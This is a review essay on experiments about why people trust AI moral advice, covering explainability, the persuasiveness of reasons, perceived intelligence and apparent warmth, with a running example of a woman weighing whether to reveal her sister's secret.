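People wanted explainability less when they had to give up accuracy to get it. Nussberger and colleagues gave participants a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, participants placed the slider nearer to accuracy. High stakes and scarcity moved them further in that direction, although the same conditions had made them value explainability more when it didn't reduce accuracy. These shifts were very small in the largest study, which had 1,344 participants. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that describing accuracy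 to participants as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

Citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a policy question before giving their view, have also weighed accuracy against explainability. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, people may value explainability less in healthcare than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favoured explainability argued that it would help people improve their future prospects and make biases easier for humans to find and correct.

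These preferences may not carry over to moral advice. A patient can do without an explanation from a diagnostic tool if she knows the tool is right 95 per cent of the time. Marta has no such figure for her chatbot, so an explanation is one of the few things she can judge it by. Nussberger and colleagues also measured attitudes to imagined systems that their participants never had to rely on.

### Showing inputs and consequences

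*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) compared explanations given to people as they worked with an AI. The 72 participants, most of them young and highly educated, supervised AI agents that searched a simulated burning building for victims. Sometimes a morally sensitive decision arose, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim. The agent predicted how sensitive the decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, then either made the decision or handed it to the participant.

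Each participant worked with two agents. The less autonomous one handed the participant any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5. Participants could override both agents, for example by taking over a decision that an agent had kept.

The agents explained each allocation in one of three ways, depending on the participant's group. The first, basic explanation described the situation and the options, and gave the predicted sensitivity. The second added a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature or the number of victims, contributed to the prediction. The third added the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead of the chart.

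Verhagen and colleagues measured trust with Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. The type of explanation had no reliable effect on moral trust or on trust in the agents' capability. Autonomy did affect moral trust, which averaged 5.81 out of 7 for the less autonomous agent and 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Only 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed a difference between the agents, even though one handed over 71 per cent of decisions and the other 19 per cent.

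The explanations did affect participants' behaviour. Those who saw the possible consequences took decisions back more often than the other groups. With the more autonomous agent, they did so more often as the decisions became more sensitive, but the other groups did not. Verhagen and colleagues interviewed 22 participants about their reasons. Some who had seen the consequences or the chart mentioned human control and responsibility, but nobody who had seen only the basic version did.

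Someone can think an agent is perfectly ethical and still believe that a human should decide whether to risk a firefighter's life, so taking back a decision doesn't necessarily show distrust. The list of consequences seems to have changed how participants saw their own responsibility without changing their opinion of the agent.

The lack of an effect on moral trust is weak evidence, because each explanation group was small and the ratings were already high. People also got quite a lot of information from the basic version. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that once an agent is reasonably transparent, its behaviour matters more for trust than further explanation. Their agents explained only who should decide, and never argued that one option was morally right.

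### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues tested moral arguments directly in their third experiment. If people follow advice because its reasons convince them, the advice should be much less persuasive without those reasons. If it remains just as persuasive, people are probably deferring to the advisor.

The 663 participants, all in the UK, first judged one of two everyday dilemmas, mixed in with five other questions. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The other is about a used car. Participants used a slider to indicate what the person should do, from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

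Participants then tried out "AdviceAI", which the researchers described as an experimental chatbot. It was GPT-4o, instructed to give useful and convincing advice. Participants asked it about two problems they chose themselves and read its advice on one of the other questions. They then read what appeared to be its advice on their original dilemma and judged that dilemma again. Landes and colleagues had generated this advice beforehand in three versions, all of which recommended the selfish option.

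| Version | Advice about the laptop | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Sell for $300: it is a fair market opportunity, the extra money could pay for education or new equipment, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | Sell for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the facts | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Sell for $300: laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that the seller will become a legend | 6.9 points more altruistic |

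The figure of about 10 points for good reasons is an estimate, based on Landes and colleagues' report that the groups given good reasons and no reasons moved 8.4 points on average when combined. The gap of about 3 points between the two groups was not statistically reliable. Absurd reasons did have a statistically reliable effect, moving people away from the advice.

The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from good reasons. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final judgements, or nearly 9 points on this scale. Their analysis should be more sensitive than that because it also used each person's first answer, but it could still have missed a real advantage of 3 points.

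Even the advice that worked did not move people very far. We can calculate a rough weight of advice for the groups given good reasons and no reasons by treating the selfish end of the scale as the advice and using their average judgements before and after it:

(16.9 − 25.3) / (−50 − 25.3) = 0.11

So on average they moved about 11 per cent of the way towards the selfish end.

After receiving the advice, participants rated how trustworthy and how good AdviceAI was, and how willing they would be to follow it. All three ratings were highest when the advice came with good reasons, lower when it came with none and lowest when the reasons were absurd. People who received good reasons also reported rethinking their answers more than those who received none, although their answers did not change reliably more. Participants generally said that the advice had not affected their answer, and disagreed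 that a chatbot's recommendation was in itself a reason to change it.

Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if they notice nothing wrong. An absurd argument is a defeater, the philosophical term for evidence that undermines one's grounds for believing something. On this account, people judge each answer separately, which fits their other finding that the chatbot's earlier performance did not affect how persuasive its advice was.

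The experiment used only two dilemmas and only selfish advice. Selfish advice might work without reasons because it gives people permission to do what they already want to do. If so, advice to make a sacrifice might need more support. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result. It is also weak evidence about ordinary bad arguments, such as those that rely on an irrelevant statistic or a subtle fallacy. Marta is more likely to receive these than advice about fortune-telling squirrels, and she could miss the flaw in a quick check.

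### The same question in a sacrificial dilemma

A separate team, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, found much the same thing with a very different problem. Their 2025 paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. The paper was published in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

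Participants read an answer from ChatGPT that was either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers left the supporting argument in half of the answers and cut it from the rest, keeping the wording of the recommendation the same. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table gives the percentage of the 1,269 participants who then thought it right to push a stranger to save five people.

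| Advisor named | Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70 | 77 |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27 | 23 |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75 | 78 |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18 | 19 |

The gap in judgements between people who received opposite advice indicates how much the advice influenced them. For ChatGPT, the gap was 43 percentage points with an argument (70 − 27) and 54 without one (77 − 23). For the moral advisor, it was 57 with an argument and 59 without. The arguments did not reliably change judgements in any of the four rows, and the small differences mostly suggest that advice had less influence when it came with an argument.

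These effects look much larger than those in the laptop experiment, but the two measures are different. Krügel and colleagues compared people who had received opposite advice, while Landes and colleagues measured how far people moved from an answer they had already given and may have been reluctant to change.

The footbridge experiment was less realistic because participants read a transcript rather than using a chatbot themselves. Removing the argument also made the advice much shorter, a difference that Landes and colleagues avoided by padding the version without reasons to a similar length. Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice, so failure to notice the recommendation can't explain the result. Some of these participants may still have skipped the argument.

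The advice in both experiments came from models that are now old. Krügel and colleagues used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and note that later versions no longer took a side in the trolley problem. The arguments were also short and the same for everyone. Neither team let participants argue back or showed them the long intermediate reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. Landes and colleagues think a longer conversation might be more persuasive.

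### Why a bare recommendation might be enough

Krügel and colleagues think people welcome advice in a moral dilemma because it spares them an unpleasant choice between two bad options. In their view, people therefore accept whatever recommendation they get and justify it to themselves afterwards.

Krügel and colleagues infer that people who followed ChatGPT's advice could not easily appeal to its authority, so they told themselves that the advice was plausible. They support this with two ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 6. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31) than those who thought the same text came from a moral advisor (3.79). ChatGPT's moral authority was rated lower (2.79) than the moral advisor's (3.19).

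But the name ChatGPT could also have made the advice seem more plausible from the start, perhaps because people expected less of a chatbot and were impressed. Krügel and colleagues reply that higher plausibility ratings could have come first only if the random assignment had failed, but the name could affect how people read the advice even if the groups were otherwise identical. Their stronger evidence is that adding an argument raised the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice from 3.29 to 3.95 across all participants without making the advice more influential, so plausibility does not seem to be why people followed it.

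The idea that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma fits the footbridge case better than the laptop case. Few people would be distressed by the price of a laptop, but participants still followed a recommendation without reasons to some extent. They also moved away from advice with absurd reasons, which they should not have done if any advice would serve as a way out. People may be less selective about advice when the dilemma is more distressing, which could be tested by giving absurd reasons in a sacrificial dilemma.

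Participants may instead have supplied the reasons themselves. The version without reasons mentioned both prices, so they could see that $300 is more than $200 without being told. The recommendation may have led them to take the selfish option more seriously. In that case they did respond to reasons, and stating those reasons would have added little. The absurd version counts against this explanation because it made the same recommendation and should have prompted the same thoughts. But its talk of sentient laptops may have distracted participants or made the selfish option look foolish.

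A better test would use a consideration that people are unlikely to think of on their own. For example, Marta may not have realised that a mortgage lender will probably ask about debts, so the secret may come out whatever she does. If a chatbot's advice were more persuasive when it mentioned this, that would be good evidence that people respond to the reasons it gives. Studies that use everyday dilemmas with familiar arguments on each side may underestimate how much reasons can persuade people.

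Landes and colleagues care about the difference because they think deference is a poor way to form moral beliefs. Philosophers have objected that people who defer don't develop moral understanding, and that their views are in a sense not authentically theirs. Someone who evaluates the reasons for herself avoids these problems, even if the advisor is unreliable. A person can also defer and evaluate the reasons at the same time. Marta might tell her brother-in-law partly because she agrees that he has a right to know, and partly because the chatbot recommended it.

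### What reasons do for the advisor

Reasons seem to have a clearer effect on people's opinion of the advisor. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an early experiment with a robot that answered questions about how its behaviour fitted its rules. Participants saw one of three types of explanation and rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way." This rating measures something close to trust in the robot's integrity. The type of explanation accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

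It accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in how well people understood what the robot was trying to communicate. The researchers' own explanations were easier to understand than both alternatives, but did not produce reliably more trust than one of them. Some of the gain in trust may therefore have come from clearer wording.

Explanations can also affect trust after a machine does something people think is wrong. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes merely explaining why a robot acted from justifying the action, which also involves stating the norms or values it upheld. For example, a care robot might tell a woman that her father has stopped taking his heart medication, although he had asked it not to. The robot would be explaining its action if it said that its software reports missed doses, and justifying it if it said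 that protecting his life mattered more than keeping his secret.

In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. They helped even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* concludes that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still see it as generally competent to make trustworthy decisions.

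This could help to explain the ratings of AdviceAI. Participants may have taken good reasons as a sign that the chatbot understood the problem and could weigh competing considerations, and so thought better of it whether or not they adopted its view. Marta, for example, might decide to keep her promise and still trust a chatbot that had argued well for breaking it. The comparison is imperfect, because the robots in these experiments had already acted and had to recover from criticism, while AdviceAI only gave advice. People may also forgive bad advice more easily than a bad action, because they can ignore the advice.

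## Perceived competence and intelligence

A chatbot that argues well also looks clever. People value cleverness in a machine that plans routes or reads scans, and experiments suggest that they also trust a cleverer machine more about right and wrong, partly because they treat intelligence as a sign of good character. But people can consider an AI more capable than a human expert and still think it less moral.

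### Inferring morality from intelligence

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies on this with about 3,900 people, mostly British. They start from the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety literature that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it cares about human welfare.

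Some philosophers disagree. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, think that any rational agent who grasped those facts would be motivated to act on them. Myers and Everett leave this debate open and ask whether ordinary people expect intelligence and morality to go together.

In the five main studies, participants read about either a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found the agent's intelligence (or morality) to be extremely high or very low. Others rated an agent low in one of these traits, then rated the agent again after reading about a breakthrough that dramatically raised that trait. The breakthrough was an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom.

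| Study (participants) | What varied | Did intelligence raise perceived morality? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A (331) | Optimistic or pessimistic expert forecasts of AI's intelligence | Yes | Higher after optimistic forecasts |
| Pilot B (374) | An AI that was good or bad at vaccine research | Yes | Higher for the better AI |
| Pilot C (362) | A breakthrough in the intelligence or morality of a chatbot-like AI | Yes | Raised by the moral breakthrough |
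| Pilot D (332) | The same breakthroughs in a more autonomous AI | Yes | Raised by the moral breakthrough |
| 1a (695) | High or low intelligence or morality, in Tom or OmegaAI | Yes, for both | Higher with more of either trait |
| 1b (739) | A breakthrough in either trait, in Tom or OmegaAI | Yes, more for OmegaAI | Intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI but not Tom; morality raised trust in OmegaAI more |
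| 2a (353) | High or low ability to achieve goals, in Tom or OmegaAI | Yes, for both | Higher with more ability, especially for OmegaAI |
| 2b (362) | A breakthrough in that ability | Yes, for both | Rose for OmegaAI, not reliably for Tom |
| 3 (365) | The same breakthrough, with participants rating how much it would change each trait | Yes, equally for both | People expected a rise for both, larger for OmegaAI |

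When people call an intelligent AI "moral", they might mean only that it understands morality. A psychopath can know what others consider wrong without caring. The last three studies therefore separated moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has.

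In Study 2b, the breakthrough still raised perceived moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised perceived moral motivation, by 0.84 points for Tom and 1.75 points for OmegaAI. So participants thought that a machine that had only become better at achieving its goals would also care more about others.

Trust changed in a similar way. Before the breakthrough, participants trusted the unintelligent OmegaAI 1.80 points less than the unintelligent Tom. The breakthrough raised trust in OmegaAI by 1.85 points more than it raised trust in Tom, which closed the gap almost exactly.

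In Study 3, people who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness. With motivation held constant, those who expected a larger increase in moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. Perhaps an agent that understands right and wrong without caring about them seems sinister, but the motivation and competence ratings overlap so much that this small negative link may be a statistical artefact.

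Myers and Everett think a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spreads to every other, explains at most part of these results. A simple halo effect should be equally strong in both directions, but in Study 1b, becoming more moral raised perceived intelligence more than becoming more intelligent raised perceived morality. Perceived danger did not fit a halo effect either. Participants in Study 3 expected greater intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, and the effect on danger varied from study to study.

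The studies have some limits as evidence about moral advice. Participants rated how trustworthy the agent would be but weren't asked what they would trust it to do, so some of the increase could be performance trust. They also knew little about the agent besides its intelligence, and several studies compared very low intelligence with superhuman intelligence, so the results don't show that Marta would trust a slightly cleverer chatbot more with her sister's secret. The measure of moral motivation also included an item on whether the agent was unbiased and impartial, which people may partly regard as a skill.

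In real conversations, people also have to judge an AI's intelligence for themselves. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, a conversational system seems intelligent when it understands what the user wrote and gives relevant, clear, accurate and prompt answers in a professional manner. The paper also cites healthcare research in which an artificial agent's voice affected how intelligent it seemed, and its apparent intelligence affected whether people would follow its ethical recommendations.

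Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training, which developers could neglect or other people could undo. Someone who trusts an AI's moral judgement because it seems intelligent may therefore be roughly right today, but would have no warning if that changed. People who think intelligence is enough to make an AI moral might also see less need for safety training.

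### Competence matters more for some systems

Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that perceived performance and perceived morality were both associated with higher overall trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps and morality was the stronger indicator for killer drones. The main worry about map software is that it will give wrong directions, whereas the objection that machines should not choose whom to kill still applies to a drone with better aim.

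Research on AI in general also suggests that performance matters for trust. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of 65 articles, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's reliability significantly predicted trust, as did some features unrelated to performance, including how human the AI seemed. Everett and colleagues add that performance predicted trust in every category of AI in the meta-analysis, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles and plain algorithms.

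Since most AI moral advisors are chatbots, performance may matter less for them than the general literature suggests. But the meta-analysis first appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its evidence was limited even then. Hancock, who co-wrote it, called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" in the slides *Trust in AI* (2021).

### Capable but amoral

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example of people giving an AI credit for skill but not for morality. Its 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose between three locations.

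In one example, the operator could try to save 34 people with an 83 per cent chance of success, 87 people with a 51 per cent chance, or 92 people with a 48 per cent chance. On average, these options would save about 28, 44 and 44 lives. An operator could reasonably choose either the option most likely to succeed or the one that would save the most lives on average.

Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. For some participants, the expert only recommended an option; for others, it chose one and they could veto it. The human and the AI gave advice of the same quality, and neither recommended a clearly bad option. Tolmeijer and colleagues tested pictures of the two experts beforehand to make sure neither looked more trustworthy or competent.

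Participants then rated both experts on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. Capacity (or performance) trust averaged 5.66 for the AI and 5.15 for the human. Moral trust averaged 4.46 for the AI and 5.00 for the human. Whether the expert advised or decided made no reliable difference.

The questionnaire also let participants say that a word did not fit. On average, about 121 participants chose this option for each moral word when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. More than a quarter of participants, then, thought words such as "sincere" and "principled" did not apply to the AI, which is different from judging it insincere or unprincipled. Participants chose "does not fit" less often for words about capacity, and for those words they chose it less often for the AI than for the human.

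This doesn't necessarily conflict with Myers and Everett's finding that people infer morality from intelligence, because the comparisons are different. Myers and Everett mostly compared intelligent agents with unintelligent ones, while Tolmeijer and colleagues compared an AI with a human. People could see an intelligent AI as more moral than an unintelligent one but less moral than a human. Rating the AI and human experts side by side may also have encouraged participants to contrast them.

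People's decisions followed their capacity trust more closely than their moral trust. In the first two decisions, they rejected advice from the human and the AI about equally often. In the fourth, they rejected the human's advice 43 per cent of the time and the AI's 38 per cent. The task may have favoured the AI, because weighing probabilities against numbers of lives in 30 seconds seems better suited to a computer than deciding whether to keep a sister's secret.

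The Indian participants mentioned earlier, who took part in a follow-up to this experiment, had more capacity trust in human experts than in the AI. Whether people think a machine is more capable may therefore depend on how they regard human expertise, as well as on the machine.

### An AI against an expert ethicist

In a study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2025), 900 people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above that of a professional ethicist, Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The comparison covered 50 dilemmas. People also found GPT-4o's advice more trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Ratings of how nuanced the advice was did not differ significantly between the two.

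*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that the advantage was slight and that the raters did not know who had written the advice. The ratings therefore show how competent the text seemed, not how competent people thought an AI was. Meincke and colleagues also note that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, in which case it could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

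Their own research used 20 dilemmas that the column published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They first asked 187 people, including business students and a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, to judge the advice without knowing its source. Ratings of usefulness did not differ reliably between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When people saw both answers and had to pick one, they chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to show a reliable preference.

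The main experiment then varied what 642 other participants knew. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time.

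The difference between the second and third groups is good evidence that the label itself reduces support for the AI, here by about 7 percentage points. The larger jump between the first and second groups is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good the advice was, but they acknowledge that the question had also changed. The first group said whom they would like to ask, while the second said which answer was more useful. Marta might find a chatbot's answer more useful than a priest's and still prefer to talk to the priest.

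Good writing may explain some of the AI's success in the blind comparison of AI and human moral responses described earlier, which comes from Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that the human responses came from undergraduates and attributes the AI's apparent superiority to its style.

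Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Its advice still did about as well as his, which suggests that a distinctive AI style is not essential. But a model can copy the tone of one reply and still write more smoothly than the original author, and the researchers accept that participants judged the substance and the writing together.

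### What counts as competence in ethics

Readers rated GPT-4o's advice higher than Appiah's, but this does not prove that its moral advice is better, since most of the questions in The Ethicist have no agreed right answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, advised caution about such research because the column's questions are so difficult.

One possible standard is agreement with experts. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, worked roughly this way. A professional ethicist judged a series of cases, such as patients refusing treatment, and rated how strongly each of four duties applied. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced these judgements and used it to predict what the ethicist would say about new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so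 it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. It was competent only at imitating a particular person, and ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases.

Skill in reasoning is a more neutral standard. A good moral reasoner applies principles consistently, notices when they conflict and follows an argument to its conclusion. A utilitarian and a defender of strict duties can both do this well, so Marta could recognise the skill in an advisor she disagreed with, but she would find it hard to judge that skill from a single answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which language models showed a yes–no bias that people did not, and preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Asking both "Should I tell him?" and "Should I keep quiet?" might expose such a bias, but few people are likely to ask a chatbot about the same dilemma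 twice.

An advisor can also show competence by noticing relevant facts. A chatbot might ask Marta whether the husband would be liable for the debts, or whether her sister has already planned to tell him. People with very different moral views could agree that these questions are worth asking, but they would disagree about how much the answers mattered. If the sister planned to confess after the purchase, for example, one person might take this as a reason to keep the promise and another as a reason to break it at once.

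An AI seems weakest by the standard of lived experience. Meincke and colleagues summarise a common philosophical objection that moral judgement requires first-hand experience of joy and suffering, which a computer lacks. Many ordinary people may feel the same, since Bigman and Gray found that people think machines have very little capacity to feel. Someone who has kept a painful family secret may know things about keeping one that are hard to learn from books.

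If readers could detect the AI's lack of lived experience in its advice, we would expect it to do worst on emotional problems. Meincke and colleagues found some signs of the opposite. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read the advice favoured the AI less than the first group, who had not seen any. These four tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, while the other 16 included problems like infidelity. Appiah had also given clear instructions in those four cases, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract, so people may have wanted a straight answer. This is only weak evidence, because it rests on four cases and an analysis done after the fact, but it suggests that people may care about lived experience mainly when choosing whom to ask, and much less when judging the answer.

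## Apparent intent, warmth and motive

A competent advisor can still give bad advice on purpose. A lawyer who secretly works for the other side does more damage the better she is at her job. People therefore try to judge an advisor's motives as well as its competence. They do this with machines too, although it is unclear whether a chatbot has motives.

### Reading intent into a machine

We infer other people's motives from what they say, how they have behaved and what they stand to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* argues that people do the same with things that are not alive. Shoppers who get an unexpectedly bad offer, for example, may wonder about the intentions of whoever or whatever made it. But a machine's intent is harder to infer. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, point out that when an AI does something helpful, people may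 credit it with good intentions or attribute the behaviour to its programming.

Some people see no intent in the machine itself. *The Social Triad Model* reports that participants sometimes answer "does not apply" to questions about a robot's social qualities. They explain that the robot has no agency, or that it serves someone outside the interaction. Clark and Fischer, whom it cites, compare social robots to puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. An audience can laugh at a dummy's insults while knowing that the ventriloquist is speaking.

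Marta could draw at least three favourable conclusions about her chatbot's intent: that it wishes her well (benevolence), that it has principles (integrity), or that it has nothing to gain from her decision. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of a security robot, measured benevolence and integrity with statements such as "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare" and "I like the robot's values." Having nothing to gain is not a trait in the standard model, but it removes a common reason to expect bad advice.

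An advisor can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Marta's closest friend wishes her well but might say whatever spares her a row with her sister. A stranger may have firm principles but no particular concern for Marta. Having nothing to gain isn't enough either, since that is also true of a tossed coin.

Goodwill is also more complicated in moral advice than in most other advice. The standard model defines benevolence as goodwill towards the truster, but Marta's decision also affects her sister and brother-in-law. An advisor who cared only about Marta might tell her to stay out of it and let her brother-in-law risk his savings. The statement about "others' welfare" in *Trusting Robocop* is broader than the standard definition, so two studies of benevolence may have measured different things.

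A brief description can make an AI seem well-meaning. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), all participants talked to the same chatbot after being told that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who thought it was caring also found it more trustworthy. According to MIT News, the chatbot offered mental health support. Most people who were told that it was caring believed this, but fewer than half of those who were told that it was manipulative thought it was malicious.

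People may believe in a machine's good motives more readily than its bad ones, although a supportive conversation would also make a bad motive harder to believe. Participants were randomly assigned a description, but they decided for themselves whether to believe it, so the link between believing in the caring motive and finding the chatbot trustworthy is less certain. Trusting people may have been more likely both to believe in the caring motive and to rate the chatbot highly.

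### Goodwill in a trust game

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied a partner's apparent intent and competence in the same experiment and measured trust with money. Their 400 participants were representative of US residents in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each played one round of the trust game, in which both players began with ten tokens and the experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent. If a participant sent all ten tokens, the partner would have 40 and could return any number of them.

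Before deciding, participants read three short sentences about the other player. These described the player as a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", identified the player as a human or an AI agent, and rated the player's skill in the game as 1 or 10 out of 10. Psychologists call perceived intentions "warmth", which here refers to whose interests the player serves, not to a friendly tone.

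On average, participants sent 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents. They sent 5.56 to skilled partners and 4.89 to unskilled ones. Warmth made a much larger difference. Participants sent 6.31 tokens to warm partners and 4.16 to cold ones. The effect of warmth depended on whether the partner was human or an AI.

| Partner | Wants what's best for the participant | Wants what's best for itself | Difference |
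|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 tokens | 4.85 tokens | 1.46 |
| AI agent | 6.32 tokens | 3.47 tokens | 2.85 |

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that people trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human, but trusted a selfish AI much less than a selfish human. Warmth mattered about twice as much for the AI as for the human, and the effect of competence did not differ reliably between the two. The researchers had expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI.

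Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that a selfish AI evokes the fear of machines that pursue their own goals at our expense. Participants may also have expected even a selfish human to feel some obligation to return part of the money, but saw nothing to restrain a selfish AI. In that case, they would have distrusted the AI for lacking principles as much as for lacking goodwill. Asking participants how much they expected to get back, and why, would help separate the two explanations.

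The effect of warmth differed between humans and AI, but the difference was only just statistically significant and needs replication. The stakes were also tiny, since each token was worth a penny. Every partner was described as either well-meaning or selfish, so we can't tell whether the first description raised trust in the AI or the second lowered it. This matters for chatbots, which are rarely presented as selfish.

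The results gave no sign that skill at the game helped selfish partners any less than well-meaning ones. This is a little odd, because a skilled selfish partner might be especially good at keeping the money. Perhaps participants treated skill as a general sign of quality, as people do when they infer morality from intelligence.

People can also infer an AI's intent from its actions. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite an experiment in which participants played the game Coins with artificial agents trained to be selfish or cooperative. Participants saw the cooperative agents as warmer and preferred them. They also favoured agents that seemed incompetent over those that seemed competent, perhaps because they associated competence with selfishness.

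### When goodwill matters less

Research on a chatbot suggests that ability matters more than goodwill, whereas the trust game suggests the opposite. Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram, psychologists at the University of Basel, tested the standard model in *When the bot walks the talk*, with 313 people in two pilot studies and 1,001 in the main one. Participants saw example conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea and imagined using it. Those who rated its ability and integrity higher trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to use it and give it personal information. In *Conversing with chatbots*, the university's account of the research, Kern (2025) reports that benevolence mattered less as long as the other two traits were present.

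Lalot and Bertram also compared an impersonal version of Conversea with a personalised one that, for example, used people's names and referred to earlier conversations. Participants thought the personalised version was more able, benevolent and human, but they did not credit it with significantly more integrity or trust it significantly more overall. Mao and colleagues found something similar with their assistant for reading posts, where a humanlike impression was linked to perceived benevolence but not to perceived integrity.

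The two sets of results may be compatible because they cover different ranges of goodwill. In the trust game, low warmth meant that the partner's interests were openly opposed to the participant's. Nothing in the descriptions of Conversea suggests that it was working against its users, so participants were probably comparing a neutral chatbot with a kind one. If so, people may need to know that an AI is not against them, but signs that it cares may add little further trust. The trust game also gave participants no information about the partner's principles, so they could not have based their trust on its integrity.

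Samson and Zaleskiewicz changed the partner's apparent intent directly, whereas Lalot and Bertram's finding about the three traits relies on correlations between ratings. People may have credited Conversea with ability and integrity because they already trusted it.

We don't know which pattern applies to moral advice. Integrity seems more important there than in ordinary chatbot use, because Marta needs to know whether she can accept the chatbot's view of promises. She also has secrets to protect, and she would find it unsettling to confide in an advisor that understood ethics perfectly but did not care what happened to her family.

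### Warm words

Developers can easily make a chatbot sound warm by adding praise, sympathy and emojis. People may mistake flattery for goodwill, but a friendly style does not reliably earn trust.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered again.

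The assistant always made the same arguments, but some versions praised the participant's questions and used emojis. Some also explained points with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. Neither change reliably affected trust. Without analogies, the warm assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one. Adding analogies to the warm version made up most of that difference.

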